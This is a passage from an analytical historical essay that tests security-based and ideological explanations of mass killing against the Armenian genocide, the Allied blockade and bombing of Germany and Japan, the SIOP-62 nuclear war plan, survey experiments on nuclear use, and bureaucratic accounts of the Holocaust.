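### Objections

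In *Roundtable XXIV-26* (Dean, Akçam and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of the book with a reply from Moses, Edward Westermann points out that Ohlendorf's explanation was his lawyer's defence strategy. Ohlendorf could not deny the killings, so he presented them as self-defence on Germany's behalf. A claim made to save a defendant's life is poor evidence of why he killed, although Moses can also cite Himmler and Hitler, who spoke of Jews as potential saboteurs and revolutionaries.

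Moses's frequent use of the word "paranoia" is the problem that matters most to the dispute between the strategic and ideological accounts. Fear of a particular army is a response to events, but fear of everyone born into a group, including those who have done nothing, depends on a theory about the group, and such a theory is already an ideology. Leader Maynard would say the same, since he regards all security thinking as ideological. Moses comes close to conceding this in his reply to Dean and colleagues, where he says that the Nazis saw Jews both as a race and as a threat, and that the Holocaust required both. "Permanent security" is then a useful description of an exclusionary idea that takes the form of fear, but it gives little support to the claim that threat alone is enough to produce mass killing.

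The concept of permanent security may also be too broad. Moses applies it to the Holocaust, colonial conquest and the American bombing of Vietnam. Taner Akçam, a historian of the Armenian genocide, answers that criminal law distinguishes murder from manslaughter for good reason, and that mass killings need similar distinctions. Frank Biess doubts that anyone can separate a reasonable wish for security from its pathological version. Moses replies that the killing of civilians marks the boundary. This might work as a legal rule, but it weakens the explanation, because if we identify permanent security by the killing of civilians, we can't also use it to explain why they were killed.

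The difficulty has been plain in arguments about Gaza since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Israel's government says that it is exercising its right to self-defence against Hamas, that it does not target civilians, and that Hamas endangers them by operating among them. Moses reports that the Israeli side also regards the October attack as genocidal and rejects any charge of genocide against Israel. Advocates for Palestinians make that charge, citing the scale of the destruction and statements by Israeli leaders. Moses, who wrote about the campaign for Boston Review, thinks both sides put too much weight on the word "genocide". In his view, Israel does have security motives, but it is pursuing permanent security, to which no state has a right. Israel's defenders can reply that the threat was real, and that destroying an armed organization that has just carried out a massacre is an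 ordinary war aim. The historian Norman Goda, for example, considers the campaign a war to destroy Hamas and far from genocide.

### The Armenians

The Ottoman leaders who destroyed the Armenians in 1915 and 1916 also faced real threats. In 1912 and 1913 the empire lost almost all its territory in Europe to Christian states it had once ruled. In early 1914 Russia pressed it into accepting foreign inspectors for the provinces where most Armenians lived. Once the war began, several thousand Armenians joined volunteer units in the Russian army, and in January 1915 the Russians won a crushing victory at Sarikamish. In April the Armenians of Van, near the front, took up arms after massacres in the surrounding villages and held out until Russian troops arrived.

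Most Armenians had no part in this, and tens of thousands of Armenian men were serving in the Ottoman army. The government disarmed these soldiers and had many of them killed. It deported Armenians from the border and also from Ankara, hundreds of kilometres from the Russian front. By most estimates between 600,000 and 1.5 million people died. As in Dzungaria, the perpetrators absorbed some of the victims, mostly children and young women whom Muslim households took in and converted.

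Security logic explains the Ottoman case less well than the Dzungar one, because Ottoman leaders knowingly harmed their own war effort. In 1916 they deported thousands of Armenian labourers who were building tunnels for the Baghdad Railway, although the army badly needed the line and German officials protested. The Ottoman leaders also did not treat all disloyalty alike. The government hanged suspected Arab nationalists in 1915 and 1916, but it did not try to destroy the Arabs, who were mostly Muslims and far more numerous, even after Arab leaders revolted with British help in June 1916.

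Other empires had comparable fears. Russia deported hundreds of thousands of Jews and ethnic Germans from its western borderlands, with much robbery and some killing, and Austria-Hungary interned and executed suspected Russian sympathizers among its Ukrainian-speaking subjects. Both had reason to be afraid, since both broke up within a few years, but neither tried to exterminate the minorities it distrusted. The contrast isn't perfect, because Russia also brutally put down a revolt in Central Asia in 1916, killing many tens of thousands of Kyrgyz and Kazakhs, and the Ottomans had lost more territory just before the war. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that any frightened empire would have done what the Ottomans did.

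The Turkish General Staff later used this fear as a defence. Akçam recalls that when it published Ottoman military documents in the 1980s, it defined genocide as the planned extermination of an unarmed and defenceless group. Under that definition, the events of the First World War could count as a civil war because Armenians had taken up arms. Moses's criticism of the concept of genocide is strongest here, because a real rebellion by some Armenians can then be used to excuse the killing of the rest.

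## The Allied blockade and bombing of enemy civilians

The Ottoman and Qing rulers answered to no voters and killed people they counted as their own subjects. Britain and the United States were democracies, and in the two world wars they killed hundreds of thousands of civilians who lived under enemy governments. Neither had a doctrine that Germans or Japanese must disappear, so if military calculation alone can produce mass killing, these cases should show it.

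### Desperation and conquest

The political scientist Alexander Downes developed the main theory of such campaigns in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) and the book *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008). He argues that states attack enemy civilians in two situations. In the first, a war becomes a long stalemate with heavy losses, and leaders grow desperate to win or to lose fewer of their own soldiers. Attacking civilians lets them keep fighting with fewer losses and might force the enemy to quit. In the second, a state wants to annex territory and sees the people living there as a danger to its army now and a source of rebellion later. The Qing conquest of the Dzungars looks a lot like the second. Only the second situation gives a state a reason to exterminate civilians, because the state wants their land empty rather than their government's surrender.

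Downes built a dataset of 100 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted a state as targeting civilians if it bombarded cities indiscriminately, used starvation sieges or blockades, massacred people or forcibly moved them (Duck of Minerva, *Tallying Collateral Damage*, 2009). MacDonald's study of colonial wars, *Civilized Barbarism*, reports for comparison that about 31% of the states in Downes's dataset targeted civilians, with the share rising from under 6% in the nineteenth century to 37.5% in the twentieth.

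Kinsella's (2008) review of Downes's book, *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, reports that desperation and the wish to annex territory predicted attacks on civilians, but cultural or racial difference between the two sides did not. Downes thinks leaders start calling the enemy barbaric once the fighting becomes severe, to justify harsher measures, which is nearly the reverse of the ideological account.

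Democracy did not protect enemy civilians either. In *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), Downes found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants in a war. One explanation is that elected leaders have to worry more about their own casualties. But by MacDonald's count, only about 16 of 232 participants in twentieth-century wars between states killed that many, so a few campaigns by Britain and the United States, which had the ships and bombers to kill on this scale, could account for much of the result.

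MacDonald's own results limit the finding on race. In colonial wars, 76% of states targeted civilians, and they were more likely to do so when they saw their opponents as racially different. Downes had put the colonial figure at only 29%, using fewer cases and older histories, so these numbers depend heavily on what historians have uncovered. Race may still matter little in wars between recognized states and a lot in other wars.

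### The blockade of Germany, 1914–1919

Before 1914 the British government expected to fight a European war mainly by cutting off the enemy's trade, since it had a huge navy and a small army. Kramer (2020), in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, traces how the policy hardened. In August 1914 Britain banned all arms shipments to Germany, but banned food only if it was going to the armed forces. Kramer says that in the autumn the government expressly did not intend to starve civilians. An essay from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization very critical of the blockade, quotes an account of Admiralty orders from 26 August to seize all food consigned to Germany through neutral ports. Ministers may have been sincere about sparing civilians, but the navy could hardly distinguish food meant for them from food meant for soldiers.

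In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a military area and began sinking merchant ships. Britain and France responded in March by banning all goods going to or from Germany. Much of this trade still passed through neutral countries, so the Allies pressed the Dutch, Danes and Swedes to limit it. Britain set up a Ministry of Blockade in February 1916. After the United States entered the war in 1917, it imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands, and Dutch food exports to Germany fell to nothing the next year.

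The tightening of the blockade fits Downes's theory fairly well, since the Western Front had been deadlocked since late 1914 and the policy became harsher with each year of war. But the plan predated the deadlock, and officials did not always sound desperate. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, wrote of sitting still in "the steady cold blooded game".

The blockade's supporters hoped that hunger would break German morale. Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, a critical review of Downes, points out that British propaganda distinguished the German people from the Kaiser, and that starvation was supposed to make the people rise against him. He thinks democracies target civilians partly because they believe ordinary people can overthrow tyrants. If so, a political idea shaped the policy, but it treated German civilians as citizens who could change their government, which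 is nearly the opposite of dehumanizing them.

Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 civilian deaths from hunger-related diseases. The German health office claimed 763,000 in December 1918, when Germany had an interest in a high figure, but the office's former president put the number at 424,000 ten years later. Cundy (2015), in *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919*, notes that even the British official history attributed more than 750,000 deaths to hunger.

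It is much less clear how many of these people died because of the blockade. Germany had imported only about a fifth of its calories. The army then took two-thirds of male farm workers and many of the horses, and the area planted with wheat fell by almost a third. Strachan adds that the authorities mismanaged food distribution, and he faults Downes for blaming the blockade alone. Kramer argues that much of what Germans called "blockade" was simply the refusal of Allied countries to sell to an enemy. But if the blockade caused only a quarter of the deaths in the lowest estimate, it still killed about 106,000 people, which would pass the usual thresholds for mass killing. Whether it counts as lethal violence against civilians or as economic pressure with lethal results depends on how one treats deaths that the planners expected but did not specifically want.

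The Allies continued the blockade after the armistice of 11 November 1918. Howard's *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany* says they wanted to prevent a German military revival and suppress revolution in Central Europe. They enforced it severely until the end of March 1919, then partly relaxed it, and ended it on 12 July, after Germany ratified the Treaty of Versailles.

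Howard calculates that 245,299 more German civilians died in those eight months than would have died at the 1913 rate. He attributes few of these deaths to influenza, relying on a 1928 German study that blamed the disease for only about 10,000 of the 271,000 extra civilian deaths in 1918. That figure is hard to believe, because he also mentions estimates of 150,000 and 209,000 influenza deaths, and monthly deaths peaked in October and November 1918, when the pandemic was at its worst in Europe. Hungry people are more likely to die of infections, so the two causes overlap, but the number killed by extending the blockade was probably well below Howard's total.

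British leaders knew the blockade was hurting civilians. In March 1919 Churchill, by then secretary of state for war, told the House of Commons that Germany was close to starvation. He said that with the fighting over, it would be repugnant to use this weapon, which fell mainly on women, children and the poor, for longer than Britain needed to secure its terms.

### Germany, 1940–1945

Britain began the Second World War with a policy of bombing only military targets. On 15 May 1940, the day after German bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam, the cabinet authorized raids on German industry. By July France had fallen and Britain had no army that could return to the continent. Churchill, now prime minister, wrote to his minister of aircraft production that "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers" was the one thing that could bring Hitler down. German raids on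 British cities killed about 40,000 people over the following year.

In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant, compared bomber crews' reports with photographs and found that only a third of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. At night the RAF could hit a city but could not reliably hit a factory. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of civilians, especially industrial workers. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, made clear that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories.

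The RAF's firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943 killed roughly 37,000 people, and British and American raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed up to 25,000. Estimates of total German civilian deaths from bombing range from about 350,000 to 600,000.

Nearly three-quarters of the bombs fell after the start of July 1944, when Germany was losing, so desperation alone doesn't easily explain the bombing. This is partly because the Allies had far more bombers by then. Downes can also argue that leaders who expect to win still want to save their soldiers, but that motive is present in every war, so it does little to explain why a state attacks civilians in some wars and not others.

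In a March 1945 memorandum, Churchill suggested reviewing the policy of bombing German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He worried that the Allies would take over an utterly ruined country and, for instance, be unable to get housing materials out of it for Britain's needs. After the air staff objected, he withdrew the memorandum and sent a milder one. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, replied to the original that he did not think all the remaining German cities "worth the bones of one British Grenadier". Harris gave German lives and cities almost no weight against the life of a British soldier, but he didn't claim that Germans were subhuman.

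### Japan, 1944–1945

American bombers began regular raids on Japan from the Mariana Islands in November 1944, aiming mostly at aircraft factories from high altitude. Cloud and very strong winds made the bombing inaccurate. In January 1945 the air force replaced the commander with Curtis LeMay, who switched to low-level night attacks with incendiaries. His bombers burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March and probably killed 80,000 to 100,000 people. They went on to burn more than 60 cities.

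In May and June 1945 a committee of officials and scientists advised President Harry Truman on the atomic bomb. It recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, to make the strongest possible psychological impression. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Estimates of deaths from all the bombing of Japan mostly range from 300,000 to 500,000.

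Downes's theory fits this campaign better than it fits the bombing of Germany. The Americans were winning, but their losses were rising. Almost 7,000 of them died taking Iwo Jima in February and March and more than 12,000 on Okinawa, and an invasion of the main islands was due to begin in November. In a radio address on 9 August, Truman said he had used the bomb "to shorten the agony of war" and save young American lives. Historians still dispute whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb, particularly since the Soviet Union attacked Japan on the same day as the Nagasaki bombing. But that dispute is about whether American leaders calculated correctly, and their private papers leave little doubt that they wanted to end the war quickly.

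### Did racial contempt make the difference?

In *War Without Mercy* (1986), the historian John Dower documented how American and British cartoonists, journalists and officers portrayed the Japanese as apes, insects and vermin. They often acknowledged that there were "good Germans", but seldom that there were good Japanese. The US government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and did nothing comparable to German Americans. In a December 1944 Gallup poll, 13% of Americans favoured killing all Japanese people.

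Racism alone probably does not explain the burning of Japanese cities. The British had been burning German cities for three years before the Tokyo raid without regarding Germans as a lower race. The American air force in Europe said it preferred precise attacks on industry, but in 1943 the Americans built replicas of both German and Japanese workers' homes in the Utah desert to test incendiary bombs, and in February 1945 they bombed central Berlin, killing several thousand people. The atomic bomb project began out of fear of Germany, which surrendered ten weeks before the first test. British camps in the South African War of 1899–1902, another of Downes's cases, killed about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, and the British regarded Boers as white.

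Racial contempt was therefore not necessary for mass killing. It could still have made the campaign against Japan harsher. Tokyo's wooden houses burned more easily than German brick, and LeMay's B-29s carried heavier loads than the bombers the British had in 1942, so comparing death tolls can't establish whether it did. Dower also found that the ape imagery softened quickly once the occupation began, which supports Downes's view that hatred results from the fighting. But American law had barred Japanese immigrants since 1924, so the war can't have created all of the prejudice.

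Truman expressed both pity for enemy civilians and a dehumanizing view of the enemy within two days. On 10 August he told his cabinet that he had stopped further atomic bombing because he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". On 11 August he wrote to a church leader who had protested that when you deal with a beast you have to treat him as a beast. It seems a leader can hold a dehumanizing idea and still not act on it.

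### Guilt and a shorter war

Leader Maynard studies the Allied bombing in detail as one of four very different cases, reasoning that patterns they share probably apply to mass killing in general. He thinks circumstances could not have produced the bombing without hardline ideas about security. Two of the six justifications for mass killing he identifies stand out in this case: that the victims were guilty and that killing them would bring great benefits.

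Allied leaders often spoke of enemy guilt. Harris said in 1942 that the Germans had sown the wind and would now reap the whirlwind, and LeMay later said that there were no innocent civilians. In his address of 9 August, Truman mentioned Pearl Harbor and the abuse of American prisoners, though the people of Hiroshima had not decided on either. Yet the British government did not trust the public with the full argument. Ministers told Parliament that the RAF was attacking military targets, and when Harris asked in October 1943 for an open statement that the aim included "the killing of German workers", they refused.

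The belief that bombing would shorten the war mattered more, and some of its advocates held it more firmly than the evidence justified. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF in the 1920s, taught that bombing's effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. In March 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, argued that destroying houses would break German morale. He cited a survey of bombed Hull and Birmingham, though the scientists who ran it had found no sign that the raids had broken morale there. German arms production kept rising until mid-1944. Because Trenchard's doctrine predates the war, it is the kind of evidence Leader Maynard needs to show that the ideas existed without inferring them from the killing.

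Some commanders in the same war thought differently. In January 1945 Ira Eaker, an American air force general, warned a colleague against "throwing the strategic bomber at the man in the street". This supports Leader Maynard's view that there was a choice. But the Americans moved towards area bombing when precise bombing disappointed them and casualties rose, as Downes would expect.

Leader Maynard is probably right that the bombing required ideas, but the essential one was a military theory about how wars end. Someone could believe that theory and still see the victims as ordinary people. The idea of guilt seems mainly to have helped people live with the policy. The bombing of Germany is one of the clearest counterexamples in history to the claim that mass killing requires a *dehumanizing* ideology.

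### Killing that stopped

The Allies also behaved as if they expected to live with the survivors. In a May 1942 radio broadcast, Churchill advised German civilians to leave the industrial cities and watch their homes burn from a distance. In the summer of 1945, American aircraft dropped leaflets naming Japanese cities that might be bombed next, though they gave no specific warning of the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the list of atomic targets, partly because he feared that destroying it would leave the Japanese too bitter to side with America against the Soviet Union. Many thousands of infants died in the raids, as the planners knew they would, but the Allies did not hunt down those who escaped.

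The RAF ended its area offensive in April 1945, weeks before Germany surrendered. Raids on Japan continued until the last hours of the war, with hundreds of bombers attacking on 14 August, and ended once the government agreed to surrender. The occupying armies then shipped in food to prevent famine.

The 1919 blockade is the main exception, because the Allies kept restricting Germany's food for months after it could no longer resume the war on anything like equal terms. The blockade was still coercive, since the Allies wanted Germany to sign a treaty and lifted the blockade when it did. Coercive killing can therefore continue after the fighting ends, for as long as the stronger side still has demands. None of the Allied campaigns aimed at extermination, though some Americans would have supported it.

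The restraint depended on the enemy having time to surrender between raids. Japan had three days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which was not enough. SIOP-62, the nuclear war plan that LeMay's successors at Strategic Air Command helped draw up in 1960, would have allowed far less time.

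## SIOP-62, the American nuclear war plan

SIOP-62, the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, was the American nuclear war plan for fiscal year 1962. It combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The government has never declassified the plan itself, but it has released briefings and official histories, many at the request of the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

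### How the planners chose targets

Before 1960 each regional command made its own nuclear plans, and several often intended to bomb the same place. The defense secretary put General Thomas Power in charge of combining the plans. Power headed the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. His staff began with more than 80,000 possible targets. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that President Kennedy received in September 1961, reports that they reduced these to 3,729 installations, which they could cover with 1,060 aiming points. About four-fifths of the aiming points were military.

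With enough warning, the United States would have launched 3,267 nuclear weapons, in retaliation or to pre-empt a Soviet attack that seemed imminent. With 15 minutes' warning, it would have launched about half as many. The plan's 14 options differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. According to the briefing, the plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and leaving parts of it out would involve grave risks.

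The planners required at least a 75% chance that one or more weapons would reach each target, and at least 95% for targets that directly threatened the United States, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). If each bomber has an even chance of getting through, two bombers give a 75% chance that at least one arrives, but reaching 95% takes five. If the defences turn out to be weak, all five weapons explode. The planners also required heavy damage. As Burr (2018) notes in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, their rules assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945.

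### How many people would have died

In June 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full attack would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, about half the population, and 104 million in China. Unredacted adds that 2.6 million Poles would die, mostly because Soviet air defences were in Poland. The historian Fred Kaplan, working from Navy papers, found a higher estimate of 285 million Soviet and Chinese dead.

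The highest figures come from Daniel Ellsberg, a Pentagon consultant who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Air Force colonels had told him they had never seen an estimate of the plan's total deaths, so he drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name. He expected them to ask for more time, but they quickly answered 325 million for the Soviet Union and China, he told Democracy Now!. In his account, *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, he says they later added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. At least another 100 million people would die in mostly neutral neighbours such as Finland, Austria and India. He puts the total at roughly 600 million.

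Ellsberg's total is probably less reliable than the 1961 report. His Eastern European figure implies that nearly all of the roughly 100 million people in the Soviet satellites would die, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 2.6 million Polish deaths. Delayed deaths from fallout might explain some of the gap. Burr (2023) describes the documentary record as elusive, but even the lowest of these estimates for the full attack exceeds 200 million deaths.

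### China

The plan would have struck China even if China had taken no part in the war. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so it posed no nuclear threat to the United States when SIOP-62 took effect. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, objected that the plan did not distinguish countries at war from those that were not. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Kaplan reports that when Power was asked about leaving China out, he replied that it could be done but he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would ruin the plan.

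Later versions of the plan let the president spare China. But in March 1964 President Johnson approved secret instructions for use if a Soviet surprise attack left no president or successor able to give orders. Commanders could then attack the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc except Yugoslavia, a communist state that had broken with Moscow. Johnson did not remove China from these instructions until 1968, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

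The military also had a reason to attack countries that were not fighting. A Joint Staff review of June 1964 said that the largest attack should "assure a post-war balance of power favorable to the United States". That comes close to what Moses calls permanent security, because it means attacking a country for the danger it might pose after the war.

### Countervalue, counterforce and assured destruction

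SIOP-62 combined counterforce targeting, which aims nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear ones, with countervalue targeting, which aims them at cities and industry. It did so because a study that President Eisenhower accepted in February 1960 had concluded that an "optimum mix" would work better than either alone.

The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that sparing the cities would save few lives, because so many military targets were near them and fallout would spread. Later estimates partly support this. They put Soviet deaths at 70 million from a no-warning attack on military and urban-industrial targets, and at 55 million from an attack on military targets alone with weapons exploding at ground level.

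Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, first wanted plans that would avoid cities early in a war. He then made "assured destruction" the standard for deciding how many weapons the country needed. After absorbing a surprise attack, the United States had to be able to destroy a fixed share of Soviet society, for instance 30% of the population, half of industrial capacity and 150 cities. Later in the decade, the Pentagon calculated that more weapons would add little. The equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of industry. Doubling that would raise the deaths to 39% and the industrial damage to only 77%.

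Planners applied similar reasoning to China. In the 1964 review, they considered what it would take to destroy China as a "viable" society and found that killing 30% of its people, or 212 million, would require "an exorbitant weight of effort", because 84% of them lived in the countryside. The staff therefore proposed a lower standard of killing 30% of the urban population in 30 cities and destroying half of industrial floor space. They also raised the possibility of using deaths as the main measure of success, with industrial damage secondary, which would have made civilian deaths an objective.

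### Why the plan was so destructive

Deterrence theory explains why the United States threatened so much destruction. If Soviet leaders were sure that an attack would destroy their country, they would not attack, and nobody would die. Planners also hoped to limit damage to the United States by destroying Soviet weapons before they could be launched, though the 1961 report estimated that even a pre-emptive strike would severely damage only 42% of Soviet strategic forces.

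Neither aim required killing on this scale. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, sketched a much smaller first strike on Soviet bomber and missile bases that he thought might kill fewer than a million people. The risks were serious, since any surviving Soviet weapons could have hit American cities, but the plan shows that the military situation allowed for alternatives.

Rivalry between the services accounts for some of the excess. SAC officers dominated the planning staff, and a longer target list justified more bombers. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the staff, later said overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created the need for a larger budget. Johnson saw SAC from the viewpoint of a rival service, and the Navy had its own interest because it favoured a smaller force based on its Polaris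 submarines, which would have threatened mainly cities.

Planning rules left fire out of the death estimates, which made them too low. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden explains that military analysts built their methods around blast, which they could calculate for each building, and left out fire because they considered it too unpredictable. Large weapons start fires well beyond the area that blast destroys. The blogger Milan, in *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates*, quotes Ellsberg's argument that including fire would have doubled the estimated total to a billion or more. Eden attributes the omission to the organizations' routines and finds no deliberate attempt to hide the deaths. Ignoring fire also made each weapon look less destructive, which gave planners a reason to use more of them.

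The anthropologist Carol Cohn spent a year among American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and described their language in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). The strategists called dead civilians "collateral damage" and talked about the survival of weapons more readily than the survival of people. As Cohn learned the language, she found it harder to express her objections to nuclear war. She observed a later generation of civilian analysts, so her work isn't direct evidence about Power's staff, but the briefing to Kennedy has a similar style. It discusses at length how aircraft would avoid destroying one another and mentions only once that casualties would be "many millions in number".

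### Did the planners hate the people they planned to kill?

Some planners probably did hold dehumanizing views of the enemy. Kaplan reports that in 1960 Power asked an analyst who favoured sparing cities why he was so concerned about saving Russian lives, and said that "if there are two Americans and one Russian, we win". Anticommunism also shaped the target list, because officials still treated the Soviet Union and China as one bloc after their alliance had begun to break down.

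Hatred doesn't explain the plan's details well, though. The targeting policy required planners to limit harm in the satellite countries, on the assumption that their people were "not responsible for the acts of their governments". Planners spared communist Yugoslavia because it was independent of Moscow. They had no quarrel with the Finns or the Austrians, yet the official history shows that the radiation there would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' own limits. Shoup and the Navy's leaders were also fighting the Cold War, and they thought the plan would kill far too many people.

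Anticommunism helped determine which countries were enemies, but it did not require the planners to see their inhabitants as less than human. The plan was still ideological in Leader Maynard's broad sense, but its ideas were about how to deter or win a war, and the planners attached almost no value to the lives of people on the other side.

### A threat that nobody carried out

SIOP-62 is weaker evidence than the bombing of Germany and Japan in one respect, because nobody carried it out. Officials may find it much easier to plan hundreds of millions of deaths when they believe the plan will prevent the war. Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". After a briefing on likely death tolls, Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014).

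Yet Eisenhower had approved the combination of targets, and the plan that replaced SIOP-62 under Kennedy still included an option to attack cities. Bombers and missiles stood ready to carry out the plan, and the pre-emptive version did not require the Soviet Union to fire first. Johnson's 1964 instructions would have allowed retaliation without a president's decision. The case is good evidence that a democratic government can prepare to kill on this scale without wanting the deaths for their own sake. It doesn't show whether a president would have given the order or whether the crews would have obeyed.

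### What Americans say they would approve

Public opinion might not have restrained a president. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 to read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and the United States went to war. The president in the story faced a choice modelled on Truman's in 1945. He could send troops to Tehran and lose 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to try to force a surrender.

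About 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 60% approved of one that would kill 2 million, according to an abstract from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford. Each respondent saw only one version, so none compared the two death tolls. A conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 was preferred by 67%.

Respondents seem to have had both strategic and punitive motives. Most wanted to protect American soldiers, but those who believed in retribution were more likely to support the strike. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reported that a large majority of the supporters also said the Iranian people bore some responsibility because they had not overthrown their government. SIOP-62's planners assumed the opposite about Eastern Europeans.

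*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a larger experiment with the same scenario, which 2,957 American adults took online in 2024. The researchers varied the expected American losses and compared a strike killing 100,000 civilians with one killing 2 million. When the scenario mentioned no American deaths, about 14% chose the nuclear strike in either version. When it predicted 40,000 American deaths, 50% chose the smaller strike and 36% the larger one. Support rose with the military benefit, as security logic predicts. But people with highly punitive attitudes on issues such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as the least punitive. More than 40% of the highly punitive group chose one to save only 100 soldiers.

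Support for using nuclear weapons also depended on which options people were offered. Among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million people, support rose from 27.6% to 40.0% when the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000 as a third option. Some who had refused to kill 2 million people now found killing 100,000 acceptable by comparison. A president choosing from a list of military options might react in the same way.

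Overall support was much lower than in 2015, but the two samples differed. The 2024 participants were paid volunteers, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, and the scenario told them that the United States would win the ground war anyway. People answering a survey know that nobody will die because of their answers. Neither experiment measured dehumanization, so the results can't show whether respondents saw Iranians as less human or simply cared more about Americans.

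### Civilians in current American policy

The United States no longer says it would aim nuclear weapons at populations. In its 2013 guidance, it promised that it "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects", and the Trump and Biden administrations reaffirmed the commitment to the laws of war in their nuclear reviews of 2018 and 2022. For *Creeds and Contestation* (2025), Dill and Sagan interviewed former officials and found that legal review had changed the plans, for example by narrowing the range of industrial targets. Some officials still use "countervalue", but they mean whatever an enemy values except civilians.

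The pledge does not rule out enormous civilian losses. Military targets often lie near cities, and Dill and Sagan found that officials still widely believe deterrence depends on the enemy expecting catastrophic harm to civilians. American lawyers interpret "intent" in a way that can accommodate this belief, so Dill and Sagan want the government to renounce civilian deaths even as a secondary purpose of a strike. They argue that stricter limits could make nuclear threats more credible and so strengthen deterrence.

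## The Holocaust: administration, economic planning and killing beyond any use

Between 1941 and 1945 Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, roughly two-thirds of the Jews of Europe. Many of the officials who made this possible worked much as the SIOP-62 planners did, at desks, on one part of a larger plan, far from the people who would die. Some scholars think that this way of working, or economic calculation, explains more than hatred does, though most people think of the Holocaust as the clearest case of killing out of hatred.

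### Bauman's theory of bureaucratic murder

Historian Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), based on German files, describes how civil servants wrote the legal definition of a Jew, finance officials seized the victims' property, and the state railway billed the SS for the deportation trains. The railway charged a one-way third-class fare, half price for children under ten, with a discount for large groups. Hilberg found that the state hadn't chosen or trained special people for this work. Any lawyer in the security police head office might end up commanding a shooting unit.

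The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), built a theory on Hilberg's work. He argues that a modern bureaucracy can draw ordinary people into murder without making them hate anyone. It divides the work into small tasks, so a clerk who draws up a railway timetable never meets a victim and can judge his work by whether the trains run on time. He learns to take pride in carrying out orders, even those he disagrees with, and leaves the purpose to his superiors. In *Through the Window Again*, the introduction to a volume of essays on the book, Palmer and Brzeziński describe this as technical responsibility replacing moral responsibility. Bauman adds that distance from the victims makes taking part even easier, and he compares the officials to workers in an arms factory who are glad of a big order and sincerely sorry about the war it will supply.

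Bauman also claims that the decision to exterminate came out of office routine. Following the historian Karl Schleunes, he describes a "twisted road" to that decision. Hitler wanted Germany free of Jews but didn't specify how. Officials first pushed Jews to emigrate. After the conquest of Poland they planned a reservation around Nisko, but the Germans who ran occupied Poland did not want more Jews there. Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the deportations, then spent a year on a scheme to ship the Jews to Madagascar, which British control of the seas made impossible. In October 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, stopped Jewish emigration, and killing became the method that looked most feasible. This is close to Valentino's view of genocide as a last resort.

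The theory explains the choice of means much better than the aim. An official working out how to get rid of the Jews has already accepted that they must be removed, and no one had reached that conclusion by weighing benefits against harms. Jews made up less than 1% of Germany's population in 1933, and driving them out deprived the country of many of its best scientists. Bauman partly concedes the point by calling modern civilization a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust.

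He also gives dehumanization a role. He thinks that for the SS it was enough to expel Jews from the German nation, after which Germans owed them nothing. Other Europeans had no reason to care who counted as German, so to win their help, or at least their indifference, the Nazis had to present Jews as something like lice. For the German officials, his theory requires exclusion and indifference but not much contempt.

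### What desk work leaves out

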